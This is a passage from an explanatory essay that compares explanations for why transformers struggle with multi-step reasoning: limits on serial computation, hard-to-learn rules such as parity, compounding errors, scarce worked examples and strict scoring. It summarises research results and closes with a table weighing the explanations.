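Writing out intermediate steps raises the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much different numbers of steps add for an input of n symbols, under standard conjectures and a slightly modified transformer design:

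- About log n steps add little, and the one-way street problem is still out of reach.
- A number of steps proportional to n is enough to imitate any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can reproduce a circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each recording the output of one gate. When the model reads a token back, that output enters at the bottom layer, so all the layers are available to compute the next gate.

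They tested this on a task equivalent to tracking five cups through a list of shuffles. The transformers trained on a constant supply of new examples from the same distribution as the test. When the models answered immediately, their accuracy was usually about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. When they wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle, they performed well. In a third version, the training also supplied these arrangements as extra answers, but the model couldn't read its own answers back. It still failed, so the extra information alone wasn't enough.

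A defender of the interpolation account could reply that there are too many lists of shuffles for training to cover. Five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are about 6 × 10²⁰ lists of ten shuffles. If training could include every list, the interpolation account predicts that the network would succeed, because there would be no gaps between examples. The other account predicts that a network of practical size with too few layers would still fail on long enough lists. The theorems support the latter prediction, although they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail.

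Adding layers also helps. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a network can solve the one-way street problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of layers. If the number of layers stayed fixed, the network would probably have to become impractically wide.

It is less clear how often ordinary reasoning runs into this limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion weights scored 20.6% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, but 5.2% after it was trained to answer without them. These problems usually need only a few operations, so the model may have had enough layers to solve them without written steps. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit applies to the hardest cases of a problem, and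 that many real cases have shortcuts or good approximate answers.

Some failures that seem to come from a lack of serial steps have another cause. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion weights, couldn't reliably look up and add more than six numbers at once. But as they point out, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can add a list of numbers in parallel.

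Perception can also be serial. If a ball rolls out of view in a video and hits several others, predicting where it will reappear may require working through each collision in turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why video generators often break the laws of physics. So the division between parallel and serial problems only partly matches the one between perception and reasoning.

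### Rules that training can't find

A network may be able to represent a rule but not learn it. Parity is the standard example. A shallow transformer with enough numerical precision can compute parity by counting the 1s, so a lack of layers is not the obstacle.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) used a harder version, in which the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. The network had enough units to represent the rule for any subset, and the training and test strings came from the same distribution. With strings of about 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

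The reason is that the slopes used in gradient descent hardly depend on which subset is correct. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets of d bits, and the rules for any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings. Being close to one rule therefore gives no clue about another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, at any given setting of the weights,

variance of the slope across the possible rules ≤ G²/2ᵈ

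where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about a billion. The bound applies to every network design, so a larger network doesn't avoid the problem. But *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this doesn't prove gradient descent can never learn parity. With the right algorithm, it is possible to reconstruct the rule from the slopes on a list of random strings.

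The interpolation account also predicts failure on parity, because the strings most similar to any given string have the opposite answer. A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguishes between the two explanations. Each example was a few small pictures, each showing one straight line, and the network had to report whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. The pictures differed only in the line's angle, length and position. With three pictures, there are only eight combinations of upward and downward slopes, and all eight were common in training.

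When the network trained only on the final answer, it learned the task with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 training steps. It learned within 2,500 steps when it also trained on the slope of each line. The pictures varied smoothly in a few ways and the training data covered them well, so the interpolation account predicts success. The network failed because the final answer alone gave it almost no indication of how to improve its reading of each picture.

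*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general measure of this difficulty, called globality. Globality is the smallest number of input symbols that together give a usable clue to the answer to a learner that already knows how often each symbol occurs. A clue is usable if the information it gives shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the input length.

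Their main example is a list of links that join 2n points into either one ring of 2n or two rings of n, and the task is to tell whether two marked points are on the same ring. Any set of n − 1 links is equally likely in both cases, so the globality is at least n. For n = 7, a learner that looks at only six of the 14 links learns nothing about the answer.

A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn this task for n of 7 or more, even after 100,000 rounds of training with 512 fresh examples each. The amount of training needed grew roughly exponentially with n, and larger transformers had the same difficulty. With random networks of links, a transformer soon passed 80% accuracy, but apparently by using shortcuts, such as how many links each marked point had. Real problems often contain such clues, so they may be easier to learn than the ring task. But a model that relies on these clues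 hasn't learned to follow the links.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality stays below some fixed number as the inputs get longer. They call this the globality barrier. They proved it only for a variant of the ring task with either one ring or three, and under technical assumptions.

Intermediate steps can remove the barrier by giving the model a series of easier targets. For parity, the model can write a running answer after each bit:

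new running parity = old running parity × next bit

where each bit is coded as 1 or −1. Each result depends on only two symbols, so the globality falls to 2. For the ring task, the model can write down the points it reaches as it follows the links, which reduces the globality to 3. Transformers trained on these steps learned both tasks easily.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that giving a model space to write out steps doesn't help if training never shows it what to write there, and they proved this for the three-ring variant. Their explanation differs from the one about serial computation, which implies that blank space should help because it lets the model compute more steps in a row.

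### Small errors over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing t steps is

pᵗ

At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them 90% of the time. Sinha and colleagues rearrange this to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. These two accuracies look almost the same on a test of single labels. At the same level of reliability, recognition can therefore look nearly solved while long calculations look hopeless, and a small further improvement can make reasoning seem to appear suddenly.

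Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt listed words, each with a number. On each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, with 32 billion weights, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

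The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but made more errors when the record contained errors. The length was the same in both cases, so unfamiliar length can't explain the difference. The researchers think that models trained to continue a text also continue its pattern of errors, though a record full of mistakes might also be unfamiliar in itself.

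A rising error rate would also fit the Tower of Hanoi results described earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always failed with eight discs, which take about eight times as many moves as five. If its near-perfect score with five discs means it solved 95% of attempts, a constant error rate per move would give about 66% success with eight.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on what came much earlier, while the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. At 99% accuracy per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance of being entirely correct. If only 50 of those tokens matter, the chance is 61%.

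Self-correction changes the calculation more fundamentally, because a model can make an error and still get the right result. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, then finds and repairs nine out of ten mistakes without damaging any correct steps. Its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right rises from 37% to 90%. To do this, the model needs a reliable way to find mistakes, such as running a program or using a proof checker.

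A model's own judgement is often not reliable enough to correct its reasoning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse, although some later studies found benefits in narrower conditions. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 started at 66% accuracy and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model started at 94% and corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder to spot.

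Models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning did better. In the running-total task, the ones Sinha and colleagues tested were not affected by earlier mistakes. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula's assumptions, that means about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

Errors that build up can't explain why Claude failed the river puzzle after only about four correct moves.

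### Answers without the working

People who publish an answer often leave out how they got it. This matters little for labeling photographs, since a network can learn to do that without intermediate text. But if some rules are very hard to learn from answers alone, as parity is, a shortage of written intermediate steps could slow progress in reasoning, however many answers are available.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this situation. They trained transformers to predict the next token in examples of parity, including some with 50 bits. Some examples gave only the bits and then the answer, while the others also gave the running parity after each bit.

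When three quarters of the examples included the working, the model learned to write it out and was always right. When fewer than about a third did, the model's most likely response was a guess without working, which was right half the time. More training didn't help, even with millions of examples.

The threshold of one third comes from how the model chooses its next token. Let q be the share of examples with working. These examples always begin by repeating the first bit. A bare answer matches the first bit only half of the time, so examples that start with that token and then stop have a share of (1 − q)/2. After writing the first bit, the model is more likely to continue than to stop if

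q > (1 − q)/2

which means that q must be more than 1/3.

Below that threshold, the model has still learned the method. If it samples tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, a share q of its responses include the working and are correct. Reinforcement learning then makes these responses more common. Suppose q is a quarter. Out of 1,000 attempts, 250 include the working and are correct, and 375 of the other 750 are correct by luck. If the model then trains only on its correct attempts, the share with working rises to 250 out of 625, or 40%, which is above the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy quickly rose from chance to 100% and the responses grew from one token to 50.

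The test strings were no closer to the training strings in the successful runs than in the failed ones, so distance can't explain the difference. The model also had plenty of worked examples, about 3.2 million. The problem was that they made up only a quarter of the total of about 12.8 million, and reinforcement learning solved this without any new working from people. Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour in multiplication and in Llama models trained on mathematics problems with and without working.

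This shows how leaving intermediate steps out of training data could hold models back, but not how much it did. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that correct worked solutions exist on the internet but are rare, and they don't measure how rare. Missing steps also can't explain why the model failed on the shuffled cups when it had to answer in one pass, because its training data included every intermediate arrangement.

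### How tests count mistakes

Reasoning may have seemed to lag partly because it was scored more strictly than perception. A speech recogniser that gets one word wrong in a hundred has a word error rate of 1%, but a proof with one wrong step in a hundred is usually wrong. The ImageNet contest counted a network as right if the correct label was among its five guesses, whereas Lake and Baroni accepted an answer to a SCAN command only if every action was correct.

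The same standard can make perception look much worse. The digit network from the start of *Deep Learning with Python* labels 97.8% of test images correctly. If its errors are independent, it will read a row of 100 digits without a mistake only 11% of the time.

Scoring is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can mark the same answers in two ways without changing the model. Sinha and colleagues measured both whether each update to the total was right and whether the model completed the whole task without a mistake. Accuracy on the whole task fell much faster than accuracy on single updates. But strict scoring can't explain the results on parity, a yes-or-no question on which networks stayed at chance.

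Tests of reasoning can also be too lenient. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, criticise early tests for language models for often marking only the final answer. In the multiplication experiments by Dziri and colleagues, most correct answers to one size of problem followed steps that contained errors, so marking each step would have lowered those scores. And all-or-nothing marking isn't arbitrary if people need the whole proof or program to work.

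### Defining reasoning by the complexity of solutions

These explanations are hard to compare partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure reasoning. Samiei and colleagues propose defining a model's reasoning ability as its ability to solve problems whose solutions are more complex than any in its training data. For example, a model could train on simple Roman numerals, such as IV and XX, and then have to read LXXXIX.

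Their formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that does a particular job. If x is a problem and y its solution, K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. A test problem counts as more complex if

K(y | x) for the test problem > the largest K(y | x) in training

They define the complexity of an input separately, as the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, a crowded scene is more complex than a picture of one object, even if both have the same number of pixels. So a recognition task can turn into a reasoning task when the scene gets complex enough.

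Their measure differs from length, since a long row of identical letters may be trivial to process and a short logic puzzle may need many steps. It also differs from most tests of new combinations, because the solutions can become more complex without limit. Samiei and colleagues conclude that more data alone can't be enough, since there will always be a problem more complex than any in training.

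No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they suggest practical substitutes, such as the number of steps in a solution or the number of objects in a scene. But these substitutes don't measure what the formal definition does. One short program can add numbers of any length, so by that definition a 5,000-digit sum needn't be more complex than a three-digit one. A yes-or-no answer is even simpler, because a very short program can print "yes" without solving anything, so the ring task would never count as complex, however large the rings. The number of steps that a general method needs is a better measure for these tasks, though it depends on the method.

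That measure makes the proposal clearly testable. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to follow rings of links for six steps and tested it on 12, keeping the total number of points the same. It was perfect on the training distribution but failed the longer test. A version given only the question and its latest step, instead of all its earlier steps, succeeded.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a similar task, in which a model has to find the end of a chain of points and is rewarded only for the correct final answer. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that if enough training examples start near the end of the chain, the model learns to move along it one point at a time, and can then follow longer chains than it trained on. If such easy examples are too rare, learning becomes impractical as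 the chains get longer. The mix of easy and hard examples can determine whether a model passes Samiei and colleagues' test, even if they are right that more data of the same kind isn't enough.

The proposal also brings back the circularity described at the start, because it defines reasoning as a form of extrapolation. That definition would leave out the failures on parity and the ring task with matching training and test data, which are among the best evidence that something other than extrapolation can go wrong.

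The table gives a failure and an improvement that each explanation predicts, together with a result that it doesn't explain.

| Explanation | Failure it predicts | Improvement it predicts | Result it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | CLIP does much worse on sketches after training without them | Adding sketches to the training data | Failure on the parity of three line pictures, despite good coverage |
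| Too little serial computation | Transformers can't follow shuffled cups in one pass | Written steps, or more layers | ReLU networks fail to continue x² beyond the training range |
| Rules that are hard to learn | Networks stay at chance on hidden parities and large rings | Training on useful intermediate results | A model trained to follow six links fails at 12 |
| Errors that build up | Models lose track of long running totals | More accurate steps, or a reliable way to find mistakes | Claude fails after about four moves in the river puzzle |
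| Missing working | Models guess parity when worked examples are too rare | Reinforcement learning that favours responses with working | Failure on shuffled cups when training supplies the intermediate arrangements |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Low scores on long tasks when most steps are right | Higher scores with partial credit, without any change in the model | Chance-level accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
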